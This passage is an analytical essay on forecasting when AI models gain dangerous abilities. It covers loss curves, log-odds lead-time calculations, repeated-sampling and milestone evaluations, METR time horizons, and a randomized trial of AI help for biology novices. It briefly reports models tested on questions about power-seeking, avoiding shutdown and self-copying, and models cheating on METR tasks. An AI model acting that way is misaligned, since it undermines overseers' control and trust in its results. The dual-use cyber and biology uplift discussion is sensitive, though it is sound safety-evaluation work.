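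Gwern explained the smooth curve as an average over hundreds or thousands of separate abilities, each of which improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Yudkowsky agreed. He added that someone could have predicted the jumps from the smooth trends if they had already watched AI develop on a few other planets and seen where on the trend each jump occurred.

Both sides of the exchange used Go as an example, but it was an easier case to forecast. Elo ratings measure how often a player wins, which is what people who build Go programs want to improve. A forecaster could mark the rating of the best human professionals on a chart of program ratings and estimate when a program would reach it. A chart of loss has no equivalent mark for the ability to break into a company.

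Defenders of trend lines had two answers. The first was that researchers do study how perplexity relates to particular tasks, and that the link can be simple. When Google tested versions of a chatbot, people's ratings of how sensible and specific its replies were improved almost in a straight line as perplexity fell. The second answer compared loss to the falling price of transistors. Nobody could have predicted the iPhone from Moore's law, but people could predict that computing would become very cheap and that more surprises would follow. This comparison supports preparing for more capable models in general, but not predicting which abilities will appear or when.

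The case for loss as a research tool has a similar gap. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on the company's behalf. He called loss an excellent tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he also described drawbacks to basing a safety limit on it. A forecast of general strength is valuable to a company deciding what to build, but the company could use it to answer Yudkowsky only if it could also say which tasks a model that strong could complete.

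Two models with the same loss can also differ in what they can do. Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *Don't Worry About the Vase* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's chart, despite being almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress between them came from later training stages. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured the effect in reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on an index of many benchmarks still rose about 52 percent as fast as the best open models' scores, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent. This estimate may not apply to the leading companies' private models.

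Even without later training, a better prediction score doesn't guarantee more right answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the more accurate of two models does not always have the better perplexity. Suppose one model answers 80 percent of a set of two-option questions correctly and always gives its chosen option a probability of 70 percent. Another gets 85 percent right but always gives its choice 99 percent. The second model's loss is higher, and therefore worse, at 0.70 against 0.53, because the loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. This probably matters less when a company compares its own base models, which it trains in similar ways, than when somebody compares models from different sources.

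Yudkowsky's sentence is a little unfair as a verdict on forecasters. Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the 13 models on the chart were scored on held-out text from OpenAI's own codebase. Outsiders can't make predictions about a measure they have never seen. The absence of predictions is also weaker evidence than many failed attempts would be. But Penn Treebank was public, and the record there was no better. In 2021 Gwern asked for a link to anyone who had said in 2018 at what size a model would learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. The person defending the trend had none, and replied that this was a far more specific question than whether models would reach GPT-3's measured level.

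The strongest reply to Yudkowsky is that companies can estimate the connection between loss and performance from past models instead of deriving it from theory. OpenAI has both measured its models' losses and tested the models on tasks, so it can build a rough table that converts loss to test results and use it for the next model. The table is most useful for tasks that some of those models already complete, because it contains only zeros for a task that all of them have failed. Shah and colleagues describe the same limit in a method that OpenAI used with GPT-4, which forecasts performance only on problems that every model in the comparison has solved at least once. That method can't make forecasts for a dangerous task that no model has yet completed, although an early warning would be most valuable for that kind of task.

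## The view that smooth proxies still give lead time

People who think smooth proxies give usable warning accept that only completed tasks cause harm and that success rates can rise steeply. But they argue that the rise starts long before most tests can detect it. Some models may complete a task once in a thousand attempts even though every model fails it in an ordinary test. A forecaster who can measure success rates of 0.1 or 0.01 percent may be able to follow the rise for a year or more before the task becomes dangerous.

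Measuring how often the attack itself works also avoids Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody knows which abilities come with which value of loss, because the forecaster doesn't have to convert loss into ability. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) took this route in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. They thought that replacing exact match with a smoother score, as Schaeffer and colleagues had done, tells people too little about the result they care about, so they kept the pass-or-fail score and measured it much more finely.

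### Calculating the lead time

The calculation is the same as for a car journey, distance divided by speed:

lead time = (danger level − current level) / rate of progress

Forecasting from a smooth proxy requires a scale on which progress is fairly steady. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are better for this than percentages. In percentages, a rise from 0.01 to 1 percent looks like almost nothing, although the model has become a hundred times as likely to succeed. A success rate of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, and a rate of 1 percent has log-odds of log(0.01/0.99), or −4.6. At low success rates, each tenfold increase adds about 2.3 units.

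Going from 1 to 50 percent therefore means covering 4.6 units. If models gain 4.6 units a year, the lead time is a year. If they gain twice that, it is six months. Here is the slower trend for a model family that starts at a success rate of 0.01 percent:

| Time | Log-odds | Success rate | Expected successes in 100 runs | Expected successes in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −9.2 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 1 |
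| After 1 year | −4.6 | 1% | 1 | 100 |
| After 2 years | 0 | 50% | 50 | 5,000 |
| After 3 years | 4.6 | 99% | 99 | 9,900 |

A forecaster who tests each model 100 times will probably see no successes at the start, perhaps one a year later, and about 50 a year after that. With 10,000 runs per model, the forecaster has a fair chance of seeing a success two years before the rate reaches 50 percent. On this trend, every tenfold increase in the number of runs adds about six months of warning.

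The danger level can be far below 50 percent. An attacker who can make fifty attempts may accept a success rate of 2 percent, which is only 0.7 units above 1 percent. The same trend covers that distance in about eight weeks.

The current level is also uncertain when successes are rare. One success in 100 runs is consistent with a true rate from about 0.03 to 5.4 percent, so the lead time to 50 percent could be anywhere from seven months to nearly two years. The forecaster needs results from at least two models to estimate the rate of progress, and if the earlier model never succeeded, its score gives no reliable starting point.

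### What a record of failures rules out

At 80 percent reliability per step, the 20-step attack works about 1.15 percent of the time. If evaluators run it 100 times, the chance that every run fails is (1 − 0.0115)¹⁰⁰, or about 31 percent. They would then report a success rate of zero for a model that can already carry out the attack.

Even when every run fails, the results can still put an upper limit on the true success rate. If that rate is p, then n runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So zero successes in 100 runs rules out rates above about 3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This approximation is less accurate for very short tests. Ten failures in ten runs rule out rates above 26 percent, not 30. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and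 Checkpoints*, call such a record of failures a "clean sheet" and trace the statistics back to 1934.

Combined with a known rate of progress, the upper bound gives a minimum lead time:

| Runs, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Minimum time to 50% at 4.6 units a year | Minimum time at 9.2 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 3 months | 6 weeks |
| 100 | 3% | 9 months | 5 months |
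| 1,000 | 0.3% | 15 months | 8 months |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 21 months | 11 months |

Ten failed runs are therefore very weak evidence of safety, while a thousand can be quite reassuring. But the rate of progress in the last two columns has to be estimated from other data, such as results on easier tasks of the same kind, because a row of zeros doesn't show how fast models are improving.

### Measuring success rates near zero

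OpenAI made an early public forecast of this type for GPT-4, a model now several generations old. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, to test smaller models many times on each problem. For each model it took the logarithm of the pass rate on every problem and averaged the results. The average followed an approximate power law:

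−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where C is training compute and α and k are positive constants that OpenAI fitted to the smaller models.

Averaging the logarithms of pass rates gives more weight to gains on problems a model rarely solves. Suppose a model solves one problem 1 percent of the time and another 50 percent of the time. If the next model solves the first problem 10 percent of the time and the second as often as before, the average pass rate rises only from 25.5 to 30 percent. The average logarithm rises from −2.6 to −1.5, about as much as if the pass rates on both problems had tripled.

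OpenAI extended the curve from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It registered its predictions before GPT-4's training finished, so they were not made in hindsight. The company had sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty. It reported that its predictions were very accurate for the third easiest group and almost as accurate for the other five, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

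However, OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems because it found very low pass rates "difficult or impossible to estimate", and the logarithm of a zero pass rate is minus infinity.

Hu and colleagues measured these low rates with a method they called PassUntil. The model keeps generating answers, and a program checks each one, until a set number are correct, usually one or two. The score is that number divided by the number of attempts. If the target is one correct answer and it comes on attempt 4,000, the score is 1/4,000, or 0.025 percent. "Infinite resolution" would require unlimited attempts, but the team stopped at about 100,000.

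A score based on one success is rough. A model with a true success rate of one in 4,000 has a 22 percent chance of succeeding within its first 1,000 attempts. That would make it look at least four times as capable as it is. Averaging over many problems reduces this error.

The team trained two families of small models, with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and used those with up to 1.5 billion to predict the success rates of the largest. They assumed a curve of the same form as Schaeffer and colleagues' accuracy formula, and fitted it to each problem separately because some problems get easier much sooner than others. For the hardest problems, they also used the loss on correct answers to fill gaps.

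| Test | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate | Error relative to actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first family | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% too low |
| HumanEval, second family | 4.40% | 4.28% | 3% too high |
| Understanding dates | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% too high |
| Naming films from emoji | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% too high |

The abstract highlights the first result, which is the best of the four, but even a 19 percent error would barely affect a lead time because it is less than 0.2 units in log-odds. The film task is the most informative case, since researchers often cite it as an emergent ability and all of these models would score close to zero on a normal test.

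The forecasts were short-range, though. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest, and about two and a half times the training compute. Its success rates were still below 6 percent, so the experiment did not test whether anyone could predict the steep part of the curve.

The team's formula worked less well on eight other tasks, in which models had to pick up an unusual pattern from four examples. On five of them, success rates rose increasingly faster than the formula predicted, so a forecast from the smallest models would have been too low. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models failed even after 100,000 attempts per question.

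Hu and colleagues proved that, under their formula, tasks with many steps do not produce such acceleration, contrary to a common guess. If every step improves according to the formula, success on the whole chain grows more slowly than the formula would predict from its early growth, because the hardest step increasingly limits overall success. They suggested instead that a model may contain more than one mechanism for doing a task, and that a better one can take over as models grow. This explanation fitted the curves well, but the team called its own check superficial. If it is right, early progress may reflect a mechanism that will soon stop mattering.

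The main obstacle to using PassUntil on agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools, is the amount of compute required. Writing and checking short programs takes little compute, but if each attempt at a cyberattack uses 30 million tokens, 100,000 attempts use three trillion.

### Rare outputs from a model already in use

A company also needs lead time after it finishes training a model, because millions of users may find a failure that a few hundred test questions missed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to forecast such failures. Unlike the forecasts for GPT-4, its forecasts are for the same model as the number of queries grows.

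For each test query, the researchers measured the probability that the model would give a dangerous answer, even if the answer it actually gave was safe. They took the ten highest probabilities, transformed them, fitted a line, and extended it to estimate how likely the worst query in a much larger set would be to produce a dangerous answer. They ignored the other queries because those most likely to produce dangerous answers account for much of the risk.

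Suppose the top 1 percent of queries each produce a dangerous answer at least once in a million tries (10⁻⁶), and the top 0.1 percent at least once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third. The method assumes that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries would then produce a dangerous answer with a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, and the worst of 100,000 with a probability of about 10⁻¹·⁸, or once in 60 tries, even though a test with 1,000 queries would probably have produced no dangerous answer.

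The team tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86 percent of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all combinations of test size and model, 72 percent were that close. The average error was about fiftyfold, so a minority of the forecasts must have been very wrong. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries did so 72 percent of the time.

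The researchers also asked a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, while varying the instructions that set up its role. They predicted fairly well how likely the most troublesome instructions were to make the model choose the bad answer. They acknowledged that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does when it is free to act.

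Jones and colleagues suggested using the method for ongoing monitoring. A company could track the highest probability seen so far and estimate how many more queries it can handle before the risk becomes unacceptable. That number is its lead time, which it could convert to days. However, the forecasts assume that future queries resemble past ones, and attackers change their methods. The experiments also covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, while a popular model may receive billions a day.

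### Splitting a long task into milestones

Evaluators can save effort on long tasks by testing the parts. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to do this for tests of dangerous capabilities, and *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested how well they work.

In the milestone method, evaluators divide the task into stages that an agent must complete in order. They start the agent at the beginning of each stage, as if it had already finished the earlier ones, and measure how often it completes that stage. Multiplying the stage success rates gives an estimated success rate for the whole task.

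Testing an attack in stages can make partial ability much easier to detect. If evaluators split the 20-step attack into four stages of five steps, the model completes each stage about 33 percent of the time. With 25 runs per stage, they should see about eight successes in each. The chance of seeing no successes in at least one stage is about 0.02 percent, compared with a 31 percent chance of seeing none when they run the whole attack 100 times.

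Højmark and colleagues tried the method on ten multistep tasks, with 100 runs of each full task and 100 of each milestone. When they required the agent to pass every milestone in order, the true success rate was within the estimate's margin of error for nine of the ten tasks. When they counted any run that reached the right final answer as a success, the estimates were consistently too low, and seven of the ten true rates fell outside the margin, because agents had found routes that skipped or reordered the milestones. An attacker has no reason to follow the evaluators' route either, so this error would make a model seem further from success than it is.

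When an agent could not get past a milestone, Phuong and colleagues measured how much help it needed. The model proposed several next actions, and the evaluators ranked them by the probability the model gave to each. A human expert then picked the first action on the list that would make progress. Picking item i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, which corresponds to a success probability of 1/(i(i + 1)). The first item counts as 1 bit and the third as about 3.6.

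The help a model needs should shrink gradually as it approaches success, but evaluators should not use success estimates based on that help to calculate a lead time. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, the estimates were always too low and had little relation to how often models really succeeded. The formula gives each action a probability of at most one half, even if every proposed action was good. A model that needed no real help over 20 actions would therefore get an estimate of at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

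Milestones also let evaluators make strong claims from few runs. In one of the DeepMind tests, two Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones, and the evaluators put the chance of completing the whole task below one in 2,700. Forty failed runs of the whole task would have ruled out only success rates above about 7 percent. The evaluators' estimate is so much lower because it multiplies four small probabilities, one for each milestone, which is justified only if a model must pass every milestone to complete the task.

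That bound is for a single attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the same record to calculate how many attempts an agent could make while its total chance of success stays below 1 percent. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it could make at least 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, it could make 10. An intruder who fails to reach a second computer but still has access to the first is much closer to the case where the agent keeps its milestones.

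### Building a smooth scale from passes and failures

The methods described so far measure how close a model is to completing one task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how fast models are improving across many tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

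They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, that took people from about a second to 30 hours. They timed professionals on most of them and estimated the rest. Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times, and METR scored every run as a pass or a fail. Where a task had a finer score, the team set a cutoff based on human performance. They then fitted this curve to each model's results:

log-odds of success = β × (log h − log t)

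where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The measure is smooth even though every result is a pass or a fail, because a better model passes somewhat longer tasks. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon grew from 2 seconds to 110 minutes and doubled about every 207 days.

The formula gives an estimate of how long the steep part of the rise lasts. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 percent horizons. If the factor is five, the two horizons are 2.3 doublings apart. The log-odds of success rise by 1.39 between 50 and 80 percent, so each doubling of the horizon adds about 0.6. Going from 10 to 90 percent success raises the log-odds by 4.4, which takes about 7.4 doublings.

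In a January revision with more long tasks, METR (2026) shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. At that pace, 7.4 doublings take about 2.6 years. Using four or six instead of five gives 2.3 or 2.9 years. Going from 1 to 50 percent would take about 2.8 years, much longer than in the examples above.

These figures describe the average task of a given length, and success on a single task can rise much faster. Suppose a model always completes five of ten tasks that take people ten hours, and never completes the other five. The curve gives a success rate of 50 percent at ten hours, but no single task has that rate. If the next model always completes all ten, the success rate on the other five rises from 0 to 100 percent in one release. Kwa and colleagues noted that tasks of equal length vary widely in difficulty for models, so 2.6 years is probably too long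 for any one attack. A forecaster should measure that attack's own success rate where possible and use METR's trend as a check.

The trend has held up fairly well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, or about five months at the current pace.

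Doublings of the time horizon may not all be equally hard, either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks from the models' results and found that it barely increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rose steadily elsewhere. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

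METR's suite also has few tasks long enough to test the newest models. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The gap is about four and a half doublings, or some 20 months of progress, and METR did not consider either number robust. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), warned that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

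### What has to hold for the forecast to work

A lead time is reliable only if progress continues at its past rate. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that this forecast looked much too cautious by early March. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, compared with 5 hours for the model Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier. At a doubling time of 131 days, that gain would have taken more than five months. The evidence for a speedup was noisy, since the new model's uncertainty range was 5.3 to 66 hours.

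A forecast about reasoning without written steps did worse. Researchers used data up to April 2026 to predict that models answering directly would reach a time horizon of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes already. The estimate is rough because the model solved almost all of the test, but even the lowest plausible value, 8 minutes, exceeds the forecast for 2028. Anyone relying on the trend would have had months of warning rather than the years they expected.

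The measured success rate must also reflect what the model can really do. Suppose evaluators measure 1 percent, and a user with better tools gets 10 percent from the same model. That gain of 2.4 log-odds units removes about six months of lead time on a trend of 4.6 units a year. A limit on tokens per attempt can also hide an ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that no model completed The Last Ones until the institute allowed at least 30 million tokens per attempt. Fixed limits cut off the longest tasks first, so they hide more of a model's ability on complex attacks than on simple ones. Repeating the test under the same limit would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

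Finally, the forecaster has to know the task. Repeated sampling requires a version of the task that evaluators can run safely and score easily, and milestones require a list of the stages. Computer programs can score all of METR's tasks, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning works best on tasks like that, so progress on them may not match progress on planning a biological attack.

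Forecasters can still use METR's scale to roughly date an attack that nobody has turned into a test, because they need only estimate how long the work would take a skilled person. That estimate depends on which person they have in mind. When METR had people fix issues in its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At a doubling time of 131 days, choosing one group instead of the other moves the forecast by 10 to 18 months.

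## Whether the harms really are pass or fail

The damage from attacks over a year is a total across many attempts, so it can grow gradually even though each attempt either works or fails. Similarly, each car journey either ends in a crash or doesn't, but the number of crashes in a country changes fairly smoothly with how well and how much people drive. People who find smooth metrics reassuring and people who count only completed tasks both overlook this. They treat a dangerous ability as something that is absent and then present, and argue about whether anyone can see the change coming.

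### From one attempt to many

Suppose a model makes N independent attempts, each with a chance p of success. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

expected number of successes = N × p

If p is 0.1 percent, ten attempts give about a 1 percent chance of at least one success, and a thousand give about a 63 percent chance. A thousand attempts produce one success on average, but the chance of at least one is below 100 percent because some runs of a thousand contain several successes and others contain none.

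| Success rate per attempt | Chance that a 10-run test shows any success | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts | Expected successes in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 63% | 1 |
| 1% | 10% | over 99.9% | 10 |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | 100 |
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 500 |

Expected successes rise in proportion to the success rate, and there is no row at which the danger suddenly begins. At a rate of 1 percent, a thousand attempts produce about ten successes, but a ten-run test has a 90 percent chance of producing none.

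Gradual growth can still be fast. If the success rate rises tenfold in a year, the same number of attempts produces ten times as many successes. If attempts also become ten times cheaper, attackers who spend the same amount can make ten times as many, and successes rise a hundredfold.

Real attempts differ in difficulty. For independent attempts with different success rates, Jones and colleagues calculate the chance of at least one harmful result as:

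1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_N)

The chance of at least one success can be large even if no single attempt is likely to succeed. A million independent attempts, each with a one-in-a-million chance, give about 63 percent. The expected number of successes is the sum of the separate chances even when the attempts are not independent, although dependence changes how the successes cluster.

### When the formula misleads

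Repeated attempts may all fail for the same reason. Suppose a model breaks into networks 0.1 percent of the time on average. If every network is equally hard and attempts are independent, a thousand attempts on one network have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Now suppose instead that one network in a thousand has a weakness the model always finds, and that the model can never enter the others. A thousand attempts on a single randomly chosen network then have only a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding, because repetition doesn't help. But an attacker who tries a thousand random networks once each still has a 63 percent chance of entering at least one. Shared causes of failure therefore protect a particular network much more than they reduce the chance that some network is breached.

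Real tasks tend to fall between these extremes. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analyzed repeated attempts at 128 maths problems and at 159 harmful requests that attackers tried to get models to answer. On each problem or request, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula implies. The average across the whole set usually shrank much more slowly, because attempts at a few very hard items kept failing. For instance, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, the average share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), or 9 percent after ten. If every problem had a 50 percent success rate, only 0.1 percent would remain unsolved after ten attempts. A forecaster who puts an average success rate into the formula will therefore overestimate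 the chance that repeated attempts succeed against a given target.

Switching to another model may help an attacker less than expected. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared the errors small models make when they estimate quantities. On three of its four data sets, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.9, and the errors in answers from different models had a correlation of about 0.6. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that mistakes overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Both studies scored short answers rather than attacks, so they are only weak evidence of how often two models would get stuck at the same place in a network.

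Defenders can also cut a series of attempts short. Let q be the chance that they notice a failed attempt and lock the attacker out for good. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then:

p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

If p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is 0.1 percent and defenders notice one failure in ten, the attacker has about a 1 percent chance of succeeding before being locked out, however many attempts were planned. If defenders notice one failure in a hundred, the chance is 9 percent. Doubling p nearly doubles both figures, so the risk still grows gradually, but from a much lower base. A lockout at one company does little to protect the next unless the defenders share what they learned.

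Expensive materials and slow work limit the number of attempts, N. Someone who can make only three attempts needs a success rate of about 21 percent per attempt to have an even chance of succeeding at least once, while someone who can make a thousand needs about 0.07 percent. The pass-or-fail description is a fair approximation for the person with three attempts, because they are unlikely to succeed until their success rate per attempt is substantial.

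The formula still holds for an irreversible harm, but if the first success does most of the damage, the useful measure is the chance of at least one success, not the expected number of successes. That chance rises steeply around p = 1/N, which is far below the success rates most tests can detect when there are many attempts. People also lose a source of warning, because defenders would learn from the first few break-ins by AI that the threat is real and roughly how fast it is growing, but would learn this too late from a first irreversible disaster.

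Decisions to release models can be irreversible in the same way. METR (2026) argued that a company may be able to tolerate a few months of extra risk from a model it runs itself, if misuse is unlikely, because it can tighten the safeguards when new evidence arrives. It can't tighten them this way for a release it can't withdraw.

### When a person does part of the work

Often the worry is that a model will help a person cause harm, not that it will act alone. The relevant success rate is then that of the person and the model together. Researchers call the effect of this help "uplift", which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access.

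A person can do a step that the model can't do reliably. In the earlier 20-step attack with one hard step, someone who could always do that step would raise the success rate from 4 to 83 percent. Testing the model alone would not show this increase. A person can also make an attempt fail by misunderstanding good advice or lacking the skill to carry it out.

The number of people who could cause harm may grow gradually, even if each of them goes from unable to able rather abruptly, because people lack different things. One person needs a single fact and another needs help throughout, so each better model enables a few more people. But if most people are stuck at the same step, a model that solves it could enable many of them at once.

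The number of steps also affects which groups are most dangerous. *Who Should We Fear More*, a mathematical model of biological risk, assumes that powerful groups are rare, weak ones are common, and every step must succeed. When there are many steps, a powerful group is the most likely to cause harm, but weaker groups can quickly overtake it as the number of steps falls.

In an invented example, ten expert groups complete each step of a ten-step project 90 percent of the time, and 100,000 novices complete each step 30 percent of the time. If everyone tries the project, the experts produce about 3.5 successes and the novices about 0.6. If AI reliably takes over five of the steps, the experts produce about 5.9 and the novices about 243. Very few people would try in reality, so only the change in the ratio of novice to expert successes is informative. Help that looks modest for any one person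 can matter a great deal when many people receive it.

### A trial of novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of help directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters turned off. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models.

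The participants then worked on their own for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together modeled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody made anything dangerous. They gave participants goals but no instructions, and allowed unlimited attempts. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

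The main outcome, fixed in advance, was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group managed it, and five in the internet group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the results for each task:

| Task | AI group | Internet group |
|---|---|---|
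| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The difference in growing cells came closest, and it was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner.

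The whole-workflow result is weak evidence in either direction. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

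Hong and colleagues therefore also looked at partial progress. They split the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps. For every step except the last one in assembling DNA, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed it. From the furthest step each person reached, they estimated the probability that AI access helped people progress at 81 to 96 percent, depending on the task. They also pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI access increased success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

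The score of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it sounds. The same people appear at every step, and nobody reaches a later step without passing the earlier ones, so a group that starts ahead tends to stay ahead. The 22 results are therefore not independent in the way that coin tosses are. Some of the early steps also require little skill, such as reporting that one has started.

Someone who counts only completed workflows can say that AI did not visibly help novices do what would matter in an attack. METR's commentary, by one of the trial's authors, notes that this surprised most of the experts and skilled forecasters who had made predictions, and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The data on individual steps also allow the reading that AI was already moving novices closer to finishing, and that some might finish with more time or better models. The whole-workflow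 result measures the right thing, since a person who gets halfway and stops has not built a virus. But it depends on nine successes, and the step results use far more of the data.

The trial shows how badly a forecaster can go wrong when using success rates on individual steps to estimate how many people will complete a whole workflow. Active Site explains overall success as the product of the chances of success at each task. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, so the calculation needs only the DNA and virus tasks. If success at these two tasks were independent, about 2.8 percent of the AI group and 2.2 percent of the internet group should have completed all three core tasks. The actual rates were about two and three times as high, respectively, presumably because the same capable people tended to pass both. Multiplying also puts the AI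 group ahead, but it finished slightly behind, although there were too few successes for the order to mean much.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans used participants' chat transcripts and notebooks to examine why so many in the AI group failed to assemble DNA. They found that one of the partial scores was too generous. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the correct materials, but many had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 ended up with a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41 percent, instead of the 21 percent the original count implied.

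Many of the failures, then, came at a stage that required a correct answer from a computer but no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the mid-2025 models made consequential mistakes at this stage that 2026 models no longer make. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded 41 percent of the time, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, it is a realistic example of how failures at one step can hide how close people were to success.

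Other evidence also suggests that the trial is a poor guide to how much AI could help a novice now. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that AI greatly improved novices' results on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against relying on novices' lack of hands-on skill for protection, because the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be much harder without a teacher.

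### Placing the three harms

Cyberattacks fit the pass-or-fail description worst. Attempts can take few resources, there are many possible targets, and each success adds to the damage. A single attack can also partly succeed. A test on a cyber range may count an intruder who stops one step short as a failure, but a real intruder who stops there may already have done harm by copying a company's files. Defenders' reactions limit the total damage and make it uneven, since break-ins surge when attackers find a common weakness and fall once people fix it. An attack that causes irreversible damage, for instance to a system that people's lives depend on, is closer to pass or fail.

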